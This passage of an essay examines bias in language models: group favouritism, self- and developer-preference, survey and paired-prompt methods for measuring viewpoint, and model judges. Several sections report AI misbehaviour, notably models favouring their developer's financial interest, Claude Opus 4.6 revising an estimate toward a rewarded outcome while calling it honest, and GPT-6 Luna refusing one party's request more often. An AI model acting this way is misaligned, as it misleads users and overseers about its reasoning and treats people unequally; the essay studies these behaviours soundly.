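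Tests on newer models suggest that their favouritism depends largely on behaviour they have observed. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put eight AI agents at a time into two groups with arbitrary names and had them divide points over ten rounds. When an agent lost nothing by giving points, as in Tajfel's experiments, the group label alone often produced strong favouritism. When agents could keep points for themselves, the typical effect of the label fell from about 6 points out of 10 to about 2.

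Chen also gave agents invented histories of how their group had behaved. Favouritism almost disappeared in histories where the group had treated everyone equally. Where the group had favoured outsiders, agents running on all 15 OpenAI models did the same. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after real rounds of play, but took sides when given a history of polarised groups. People also conform to their group, but few football supporters would switch to the other team because their friends had been generous to its fans.

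A model's preference for itself is also easy to redirect. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match positive and negative words with the names of competing AI systems. On its public website, GPT-4o matched 98 per cent of the words in GPT's favour when the alternative was Gemini. Through the API, where it had no information about which model it was, the figure was 53 per cent, roughly chance. Telling it that it was ChatGPT raised the figure to 94 per cent, and telling it that it was Gemini lowered it to 0.2 per cent. Lehr and colleagues argue that the model is doing more than playing a role, partly because instructions to be neutral left Gemini's preference unchanged. Even so, the preference depends on the name the model is given, unlike a mother's preference for her son.

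Some models also favour the company that made them. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a user who was considering an investment in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, its developer, than when it was in OpenAI. OpenAI's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. In another test, Anthropic's coding agent graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled as coming from different ones. It gave higher marks to answers labelled as an old Claude model's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's. A model can therefore serve its developer's financial interest without having a financial interest of its own.

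The argument from human partiality also assumes that a model's slant comes from limited experience. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) attributes the geopolitical slants of the models it tested to post-training, whereas Waight and colleagues produced a slant by adding news to the corpus, so a slant can come from either source. A slant from post-training is more like that of a press officer who has learned what the employer wants to hear, which people don't excuse on grounds of limited experience.

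### Learning from experience

Someone who moves abroad may discover within a week that several old assumptions were wrong, and remember this for years. A model's weights stay fixed after training unless its developers train it again, so correcting the model in one conversation has no effect on the next unless software saves the correction and adds it to later prompts.

Within a conversation, though, models can learn quickly, as Chen's agents did from ten rounds of play. A search tool can also supply facts the corpus lacked. A capable model whose corpus ended in 1913 could use one to find out about penicillin.

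But the text a search tool supplies may itself be slanted. Li and colleagues found that articles from one country's state media moved models' answers toward that country's territorial claims. A model may also discount some of what it finds. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested which version models preferred when given contradictory information in different languages. Models from both Eastern and Western developers were biased against Russian text and tended to favour Chinese, and the Eastern models never preferred Russian to Turkish. Gadamer's good reader lets a text correct an expectation, but these models favoured or discounted a text partly because of its language. Many people treat foreign newspapers the same way, so the comparison with people holds fairly well here.

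Experience also includes consequences. A cook who follows a bad recipe tastes the result. A model that runs the code it writes gets feedback of this kind, since the program either works or fails. A model that gives a one-sided answer about a strike usually gets no such feedback, except perhaps a complaint from the user.

### Knowing and disclosing where one stands

Haraway's advice to state where one sees from assumes that speakers know this, but a language model may not. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, when asked which version of Claude they were, both readily answered Claude 2.0. When asked the current year, Talkie gave answers centred on 1860, though its corpus ran to 1930. Listeners can't easily work out a model's background either, because its poll answers may not match those of any social group, and it can repeat a phrase from scripted state news without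 naming the newspaper.

A model may also deny a bias that it shows. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause depending on the answer. In one run, the good cause would get the money only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, it started at 54 million and called 48 million its honest answer "regardless of how the question is framed". It then kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million. A Qwen model given a similar bet reasoned openly about choosing a number that would help the good cause. Betley and colleagues warn against using their tests to rank models, because they developed most of the tests on Claude, and many of the biases were small.

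A person who wants a particular answer may also keep adjusting an estimate and sincerely believe it is honest. Kelly's explanation of why people overlook their own biases also applies here.

Developers can disclose what a model was trained on in far more detail than anyone could disclose what a person has read and heard. Luo and colleagues, for example, list the ten sources of their corpus and the share of text from each. Users may therefore find it easier to allow for the bias of a model with a published corpus than for that of a stranger. Most large commercial models lack this advantage because their developers seldom publish the corpus.

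### Breadth of reading

Models are trained on far more text than any person reads. Someone who reads a 100,000-word book every week for 70 years gets through about 364 million words. Luo and colleagues' corpus, which is small by current standards, contains roughly 110 times as many words, and the pretraining text of Olmo 3 about 13,000 times as many. Even a model trained only on old books has been trained on writing by both suffragists and their opponents, while many voters in 1913 had not read both sides.

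This is the best reason to treat a model more generously than a person, but it matters more where writers disagreed in print than where they all left something out. A housemaid in 1913 who had read ten books knew what the work did to her hands and what her employers said when they thought she wasn't listening, but few people wrote such things down. In Nguyen's terms, giving the model more books would be like adding professors of aesthetics to the network, which would still be a bubble.

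Wide reading can also make an answer seem better supported than it is, because many of the texts may copy one source. Nguyen borrows an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which someone looks through a stack of identical newspapers and grows more confident with each copy.

### Answering for an opinion

People who give bad advice can lose friends, customers or a job, and others can ask them to explain themselves. Haraway calls knowledge claims irresponsible if nobody can hold the speaker to account. A model can produce an explanation on request, but it has no reputation or income to lose, and it may give a different explanation if asked again.

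Companies can be held responsible for what their models say. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That remedy works when a false statement costs a customer money. It is much less useful against a chatbot that consistently describes one political party's policies more warmly than another's, because the chatbot can do this without saying anything false or causing any one user a loss. And if someone downloads a model and runs it privately, its developer may never learn what it said. Readers of an unsigned reference book may not know whom to blame for an error either, but the book usually has editors who can print a correction.

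The argument from human partiality is therefore strongest for missing facts, which a user can supply to a model just as they could to a person. It is weaker when the slant comes from post-training, when the model generates text denying the slant, or when nobody is accountable for it.

### Many people asking the same model

Even if a model were only as partial as a well-read person, the number of people it advises would be a reason to treat it differently. Hu and colleagues reported in 2023 that over 100 million people were using ChatGPT. More than a billion people now use AI.

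The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed why independent mistakes matter. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and none influences another. At least 51 must be right for the majority to be right. The probability of exactly k correct answers is the number of ways to choose k people from 101, written C(101, k), times 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k). Adding these up gives:

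chance of a correct majority = sum from k = 51 to 101 of C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k) ≈ 0.98

On average about 61 of the 101 people will be right, and the number seldom falls as low as 50. If 101 copies of one model replace the people and always make the same mistakes, they are either all right or all wrong. Their majority is then right 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single copy.

Much of the benefit disappears even if only some of the group use the model. In the table, some people repeat the answer of a model that is right 60 per cent of the time, and the rest judge independently with the same accuracy.

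| People who repeat the model's answer | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 of 101 | 98% |
| 10 of 101 | 92% |
| 20 of 101 | 73% |
| 30 of 101 | 61% |
| 101 of 101 | 60% |

If 20 of 101 people repeat the model's answer and it is wrong, at least 51 of the other 81 must be right for the majority to be right, which happens only about a third of the time.

Real groups of people don't reach 98 per cent so easily, because they share schools, newspapers and friends. Copying can also be sensible. Nguyen notes that scientists who accept climate research without checking the data still add some weight to it if they have good reasons for choosing whom to trust. And if a model were right 99 per cent of the time, everyone would do better to copy it than to vote. Copying a model is most dangerous on questions where it is no more accurate than its users, or where its errors all favour one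 side.

Using models from different companies would help offset one model's partiality if their errors differed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each request from each model, and used software to score the answers' similarity in meaning. Average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of different models. The researchers reported that when 25 models were asked to write a metaphor about time, their answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

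In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the time test with 15 newer models and reanalysed some of the original answers. They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the new answers and weavers in 13.6 per cent. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

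Their more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and such answers naturally have little in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8, which the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some unexplained similarity remains. But neither study tested people, whose answers may also be similar to one another.

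Models that use similar metaphors don't necessarily make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured mistakes by comparing forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that overlapping training text, similar post-training and similar designs may explain this. However, it calculated each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Any two forecasters who stay close to 50 per cent will have strongly correlated errors, because both forecasts are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't.

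Models may also agree because some questions are easier than others, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out. Suppose two models are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent of questions and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they would match on 68 per cent. Suppose instead that both models always answer half the questions correctly because those questions are easy, and that each has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right on each of the others. Each model is still right 80 per cent of the time, but they match on 76 per cent of questions without having influenced each other or shared any training text.

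Betley and colleagues found that Claude favored its developer when users asked about the AI bubble but OpenAI's models did not, so comparing the two could expose that slant. The comparison would not expose a view that both hold, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues found many views that all eight assistants they studied shared. Some of that agreement may be justified, and some may come from text that all eight learned from. To tell which, researchers need to compare the answers with something other than another model.

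## Measuring a model's viewpoint

Researchers can find out whose views a model's answers resemble by asking it opinion-poll questions and comparing its answers with those of the people polled. They can check whether it treats both sides of a dispute equally by asking it to help each side and comparing the results. Either method reduces thousands of answers to a few numbers, which can depend as much on the test as on the model.

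### Comparison with a population

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced a method that became standard. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans. They recorded the probability each model gave to each option letter, rather than a single answer. They then excluded any option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, so that the model's answer had the same form as a poll result.

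They then compared the model's percentages with the public's using the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work it takes to turn one set of percentages into the other, where moving all the answers by one option counts as 1. The score for a question is:

score = 1 − Wasserstein distance ÷ (number of options − 1)

Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". People choose them 10, 20, 40 and 30 per cent of the time, and the model gives them 0, 0, 10 and 90 per cent. Turning the people's answers into the model's means moving 30 per cent of them one place, 20 per cent two places and 10 per cent three places. The distance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.0. The largest possible distance is 3, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match.

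Many simpler measures ignore the order of the answer options. If everyone surveyed answered "a great deal", such a measure would give the same score to a model that always answered "a fair amount" and one that always answered "not at all".

The score measures the size of a difference but not its direction. In the example, a model at 30, 50, 20 and 0 per cent would also score 0.67, although it errs toward the other end of the scale. A model that is too liberal on every question can therefore get the same average as one that is too liberal on half of them and too conservative on the rest. To establish viewpoint bias, a researcher has to check the direction of each difference.

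A model also scores higher if it spreads its probability evenly across the answers. A model that gave each of the four options 25 per cent would score about 0.87, far better than the model with a strong opinion, even if it had learned nothing about the subject. This may explain why, in 2023, OpenAI's small base model ada scored between 0.79 and 0.82 with every ideological group from very conservative to very liberal, while the later and more capable text-davinci-003 scored between 0.66 and 0.72. Text-davinci-003 tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99 per cent.

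Santurkar and colleagues compared nine language models' answers with the American public's. On most topics, they matched about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. All nine models were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. These models are long obsolete. The researchers called their measure of agreement a probe, not a target, partly because a model that matched some groups more closely would also match their racist views.

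### Preference for the letter A

A model may choose an option because of its label. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They shuffled the answers into many different orders but kept the letters in alphabetical order. A model that responded only to the meaning of the answers would then choose each letter equally often, so they defined a preference for A as:

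A-bias = share of answers labelled A − 1 ÷ number of options

All the models had a substantial A-bias, meaning they tended to choose the answer labeled "A". The bias was strongest in small models, and post-training did not reduce it much. Reversing the order of the two answers to a question about sex could change the imaginary population implied by GPT-2's answers from mostly male to mostly female.

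Averaging over the orders removes this effect, but the averaged answers may show very little preference either way. Suppose a model picks A 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, whatever A stands for. It answers yes 80 per cent of the time when yes comes first and 20 per cent when it comes second, which averages to 50 per cent. Another model might answer yes 80 per cent of the time in one order and 60 per cent in the other. Its average of 70 per cent suggests a real lean toward yes.

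After averaging, most of the 43 models gave answers close to an even split, whatever the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that this explains many earlier claims about which groups a model represents best, because evenly spread answers will match whichever group's answers are most evenly spread.

Census questions are a harsh test, since a model has no sex or health insurance to report and an even split between answers may be sensible. But the same pattern appeared in the opinion surveys that earlier studies used. Among models with more than 70 billion parameters, post-training tended to bring the answers closer to the census figures, so the problem may be smaller in today's large assistants.

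### Forced choices and missing answers

Leaving out refusals can make a model that hardly ever answers look opinionated. Suppose a model gives a 95 per cent probability to refusing, 4 per cent to agreeing and 1 per cent to disagreeing. If refusals are dropped and the other two probabilities are rescaled to total 100 per cent, the model appears to agree 80 per cent of the time. Santurkar and colleagues compared refusals separately, but someone who saw only the main score would not know how rarely the model answered. A questionnaire with no option to refuse has the same effect. GPT-4o ranked the value of lives by country when it had no such option, but stopped doing so when Khan and colleagues let it answer "no preference".

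Current models are bad at predicting when people will decline to take sides. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three recent models six facts about each of 340 Americans, including age, education and party. The models then predicted how each person had answered two questions in the 2022 General Social Survey. One was whether vaccines are safe. In the survey, 70 per cent of the 340 agreed that they are, 4 per cent disagreed and 26 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed.

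GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everybody would agree and nobody would give the neutral answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34 per cent would disagree, about eight times the true share, and that 5 per cent would be neutral. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly right on average, but it put 63 per cent of people in a single category and predicted the neutral answer for only 1 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest errors, in opposite directions, so a researcher who used only one of them would have drawn a false conclusion about the public without any sign that it was wrong.

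On the other question, about confidence in federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety, the models chose the middle option too often, so they do not simply avoid the middle of a scale. Huang and Lee suggest that the models avoid answers that express no opinion, because many people who tick "neither agree nor disagree" mean that they don't know. They cite another comparison in which people chose "not sure" 16 per cent of the time and simulated respondents chose it 4 per cent of the time.

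These models were predicting other people's answers, so the results don't show what the models would answer by default. They do show that the problem with surveys has changed since the 2023 tests. Claude and Gemini gave almost the same predictions every time, and their answers were far from an even split, but the predictions were still wrong.

### Predicting individuals and matching the whole population

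Huang and Lee also tested whether a better prompt would help. They moved party identification to different places in the description of each person, and replaced a casual description with a formal survey record. They compared the predictions for individuals with the real answers using an agreement statistic that counts large misses more heavily, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They measured the difference between the predicted and real distributions with the Wasserstein distance.

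Changing the prompt raised agreement with individuals in 23 of 24 comparisons, although only seven of these gains remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The effect on the distribution varied by model. For confidence in federal oversight, the formal prompt moved the predictions of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini closer to the real distribution. It moved Claude's further away, by 0.036 on average, although Claude's agreement with individuals rose by 0.046.

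One set of predictions can get more individual answers right than another and still be further from the group's overall split. Suppose that in a group of ten people, five would answer yes and five no. The first set gets three of each right, so it has six correct answers and predicts the true split of five to five. The second gets all five yes answers right but only two of the no answers, so it has seven correct answers but predicts eight yeses and two noes.

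A researcher who picks a prompt because it predicts individuals well may get a less accurate picture of the population, because comparison with a population uses the distribution of answers. Errors can also be larger for one group than another. On vaccine safety, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 1.62 categories for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. A simple statistical model given the same six facts matched individuals better than the language models did in four of six cases, with no clear difference in the other two.

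When Huang and Lee reran the same prompt one to two months later, the distance on vaccine safety had also changed, falling by 0.085 for GPT-5.4-mini and rising by 0.044 for Claude. The study covers only two questions and 340 people who don't represent the whole country, so the exact figures may not hold for other surveys. Still, a prompt's effect on one model in this study did not predict its effect on another.

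### Asking in many ways

Testers usually address these problems by asking each question many times and in many forms. A careful tester paraphrases the question, reverses it, shuffles the options, offers "not sure" as an answer, and samples several responses to each version.

Testers can separate a model's support for a statement from a general tendency to agree by also presenting the opposite statement. Suppose a model agrees 70 per cent of the time that a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, and 60 per cent of the time that it should not. If the tendency to agree adds the same amount to both figures, that amount is (70 + 60 − 100) ÷ 2, or 15 percentage points. The model's support for the charge is then 70 − 15, or 55 per cent. A tester who used only the first statement would have mistaken this slight support for strong support. The calculation works only if the two statements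 are opposites. It would fail for "taxes are too high" and "taxes are too low", because a model could consistently reject both.

Asking a question in several wordings measures a model's viewpoint better than repeating one wording. If a model is about evenly divided, asking the same question 2,160 times gives a figure with a standard error of about one percentage point. But that figure describes the model's response to one wording, and another wording might easily move it by twelve points. If the 2,160 answers were spread over 72 wordings that typically differ by that much, the standard error of the overall average would be under two points. Ceron and colleagues used 2,160 answers and 72 wordings in their study of political text in training corpora.

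The multiple-choice format may distort the results, and asking each question in more wordings would not fix that. Osman and colleagues found that Gemma's written replies often took a different stance from the options it chose. People also seldom give a chatbot a list of lettered answers. Tests of open-ended answers are closer to ordinary use, but someone has to read and grade the text.

### Tests of equal treatment

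OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of models' open-ended answers to political questions in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions covering 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. One charged conservative question begins with the claim that the country "is being invaded", while its liberal counterpart refers to "racist border militarization".

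Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer from 0 (unbiased) to 1. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

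That last result is hard to interpret because the paired questions differ in length, vocabulary and what they ask for, so the liberal ones may simply be more provocative. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI leaves a key term undefined. The five faults do serve as a working definition, but two of them concern how the model treats the user rather than the two sides.

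OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, nearly one in a hundred of those political responses could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering nine kinds of task on each of 150 topics. The prompts in a pair make the same request from opposing sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the two answers and judged whether the first was better, the second was better, or both were similarly helpful. The test separately counts how often a model refuses and how often it mentions opposing views.

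Anthropic has since reported results for newer models. *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* gives the April 2026 scores. The October scores appear in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a largely automated website.

| Date of report | Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|---|
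| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

The rise to 99 per cent may be a real improvement, but The Stochastic Parrot could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the October run. Its own test used 36 pairs and judges from outside Anthropic. The judges rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. The test is too small to distinguish 95 per cent from 99, because its margins of error range from 82 to 100 per cent.

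The November 2025 scores also describe products as much as models. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' standing instructions, which for Claude include directions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference. A business that builds its own service on Claude can replace them, so the published score may not apply to that service.

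Anthropic says there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". The US government adopted one for its own purchases in July 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order defines neutrality partly by developers' intentions, since they must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. A model that picked up a lean from its corpus without anyone intending it might comply. Tests of a model's answers can detect a lean, but not whether its developers intended it.

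### What paired prompts can miss

Paired prompts are good at exposing obvious double standards, such as when a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, or helps one side and refuses the other. Repeating a pair can reveal subtler cases. According to The Stochastic Parrot, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version of one email request in seven of ten attempts and the Democratic version in one of ten. If the model treated both versions alike, a gap at least that large would occur only about one time in fifty.

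The overall percentage doesn't show which side gets the better answer. A score of 95 per cent on 1,350 pairs leaves about 68 uneven ones. If 34 of these favour each side, the model is inconsistent but has no lean, whereas 60 favouring the same side would show a clear lean. Amayuelas and colleagues found such a lean, with failures in the same direction in all eleven models they tested.

The scoring can also hide a small but constant advantage. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which documents the test, a pair counts as even-handed if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. Suppose that on every pair the judge gives that verdict a probability of 55 per cent and gives the remaining 45 per cent to "the left-wing answer is better". The model would score 100 per cent. Publishing the average probability of each verdict would reveal the lean.

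A model that helps both sides equally could still help both badly, or use one side's vocabulary in both answers. If one side is factually wrong, equally persuasive essays may mislead the reader. The test also can't detect that a model ignores a third side, because each pair includes only two.

The prompts may also differ from what people ask. Many of them request arguments, essays, stories or jokes for one side. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 per cent of US conversations with Claude in one week. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most users who asked about the election wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. A corpus probably contains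 little about such contests, so a model may rely on sparse or one-sided text when users give its answer the most weight. A test built on national topics such as abortion and police reform would not reveal this problem.

### When the judge is a model

OpenAI and Anthropic both used their own models as judges. A judge may give higher scores to its own company's style, but this matters less in a paired test because both answers come from the same model, so any such bias should roughly cancel out.

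Comparing paired answers does not cancel out the judge's own political lean. If the judge rates left-wing arguments more highly, it will mark some equal pairs as favouring the left and miss some pairs in which the right-wing answer is slightly better. When the judge grades one answer at a time, as in OpenAI's test, it will probably treat an assumption it shares with the model as neutral and give the answer a good score.

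A judge can also miss a bias because its own perspective is limited. Suppose a corpus lacks the strongest argument against rent control. A model trained on it writes an essay that leaves the argument out, and a judge trained on similar text cannot detect the omission. An economist who opposes rent control would notice it. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support, and people on that side are best able to tell whether it does.

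OpenAI checked its judge's scores against reference answers that it had written for the questions. Anthropic compared its judge with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. High agreement is easy to reach when most pairs are even-handed. If two judges each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

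κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The model graders agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, and chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement, so kappa is about 0.56, close to the 0.55 that Anthropic reports. If the human graders also passed about 90 per cent of pairs, their 85 per cent agreement would be barely better than chance. People may therefore often disagree about which answers are even-handed. The models could agree more because they grade more carefully or because they miss the same problems.

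Using judges from different companies can reveal some disagreements about the standard, though it won't correct an error that all the judges make. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that its two judges, Claude and GPT-5, differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only described the issue as complex, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Llama's score of 66 per cent therefore partly reflects Claude's stricter grading.

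Human raters can measure a model's viewpoint if they come from more than one side. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. Party loyalty can't easily explain a judgement that both parties share. But the raters were judging how the answers came across, and an accurate answer may seem slanted to readers of either party if the facts favour one side.

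Because human raters are slow and expensive, researchers often have them grade only a sample, then use those grades to correct the model judge, as Waight and colleagues did in their study of state media. Controls take even less time and money. A tester can show the judge every pair of answers in both orders, since a judge that chooses between lettered verdicts may favor the letter A. The tester can also take well-matched pairs, weaken one answer, and count how often the judge picks the other.

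Suppose the judge catches 80 per cent of the weakened pairs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the matched ones. If it flags 14 per cent of a model's real pairs, the true share of uneven pairs is about (14 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 12 per cent. The tester should weaken left-wing and right-wing answers in equal numbers and measure the judge's detection rate for each side separately, because a judge might catch 90 per cent of the weakened left-wing answers but only 60 per cent of the right-wing ones. If a model then gave each side the weaker answer 50 times, the judge would flag 45 cases against the left and 30 against the right, and a model with no lean would appear to favour the right.

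## Judging and using a model that could not have known better

A low test score can mean that a model reasons badly or that its corpus never contained the answers. A tester who confuses the two may reject a useful model over unfair questions, or blame the corpus for bad reasoning. People who use a model's answers as evidence have the same problem, because an answer can't reflect facts that were missing from the corpus.

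### Separating ignorance from error

Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie-1930 with the same architecture and the same amount of training compute, but trained it on FineWeb's web pages instead of text from before 1931. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but the gap roughly halved when the researchers removed questions that were anachronistic for 1930.

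A few unfair questions can have this effect. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and 20 of them concern things that came after 1930. The twin answers 60 correctly, including 12 of those 20. Talkie can only guess at the 20 and gets five right, but it gets 43 of the other 80, for a total of 48. Talkie is 12 percentage points behind on the whole test but about six behind on the 80 fair questions.

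The cutoff doesn't account for the rest of the gap, which Levine and colleagues suspect comes from poor transcriptions and a different mix of subjects. The twins therefore differ in more than the years their text covers. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, point out that no available model differs from a period model only in its cutoff. To isolate the effect of the date, researchers would have to match the modern text's subjects to those of the old text and add the same transcription errors.

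Somebody also has to recognise anachronistic questions, and some are easy to miss. Astronomers counted eight planets until they found Pluto in 1930, then nine until they reclassified it in 2006. A model with a 1913 cutoff would presumably answer eight, and a modern tester would mark that correct, even though the model's corpus contained nothing about Pluto.

A tester can start investigating a wrong answer by searching the corpus. Suppose a model with a 1913 cutoff gives a fungus as the cause of beriberi, as at least one reference work of the time did. Christiaan Eijkman had linked the disease to polished rice in the 1890s, so the corpus probably contains a better explanation, and the cutoff doesn't excuse the answer. If a search finds nothing, the tester can put the missing evidence in the prompt and ask again. A corrected answer suggests that the model only lacked information. If the answer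 is still a fungus, the balance of views in the corpus or the post-training may be responsible, though a small model may also fail to use anything in a long prompt. The tester can check for that by supplying an uncontroversial fact and seeing whether the model uses it.

### Tests have a perspective too

Tests written today can be unfair to models from other places as well as other times. Developers often measure a model's knowledge with MMLU, a set of English exam questions in 57 subjects, and translate the questions to test models in other languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators record whether answering each of 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject, required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. At least three annotators reviewed each question.

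By majority vote, 28 per cent of the questions required regional or cultural knowledge. The share was 68 per cent in the humanities but only about 3 per cent in science and mathematics. North America or Europe was the subject of 84.9 per cent of the questions that required regional knowledge. Western culture was the subject of 86.5 per cent of those that required cultural knowledge, and most of these were about the United States. One subject, Moral Scenarios, asks for judgements by "moral standards in the US", so a model could fail it by reasoning well from another society's standards.

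The annotators judged that only 2.4 per cent of the questions had answers that change with time, but that doesn't make the test fair to a period model. For example, the answer to "Who invented the transistor?" never changes, yet no text from 1930 contains it.

Singh and colleagues then compared 14 models. Restricting the test to culturally specific questions produced an average of 5.7 changes in rank, compared with 3.4 for the other questions. Some of that difference may be chance, because smaller tests give less stable rankings and there were only about 800 culturally specific questions, compared with more than 2,000 others. Culturally specific questions can be appropriate, as in an exam on American law, but a developer shouldn't translate that exam into Swahili and report the result as general knowledge.

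In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested when a translated exam can replace a local one. They gave 29 models a translated MMLU and tests written in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian or Lithuanian, then checked whether the translated score helped predict the local score after controlling for a model's size and its command of the language. For Swedish university entrance and professional exams, the translated score explained a further 12.8 per cent of the variation between models. For questions about Swedish people and events, it added nothing significant. The translated test put roughly 95 per cent of pairs of models in the same order as the closest local exams, but only about 75 per cent in the same order as the questions about Sweden. The questions about Sweden were also the only ones without multiple-choice options, so the format may explain part of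 the result.

The researchers used GPT-5.2 to label culturally specific questions. It found 96.2 per cent of the questions that people had marked as culturally specific in the local tests, but only 61.7 per cent of those in a sample from MMLU, where the cultural cues were often implicit. People tend to overlook the assumptions of their own culture, and a model trained largely on American text may overlook American ones for a similar reason.

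Questions written locally can also change how the leading models rank. *MSQA* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.5 Plus came second on both an English and a Chinese test of facts, but eighth on questions from 11 languages and their cultures. GPT-5.2 rose from seventh on the English test to third on those questions.

### Answers from inside a period

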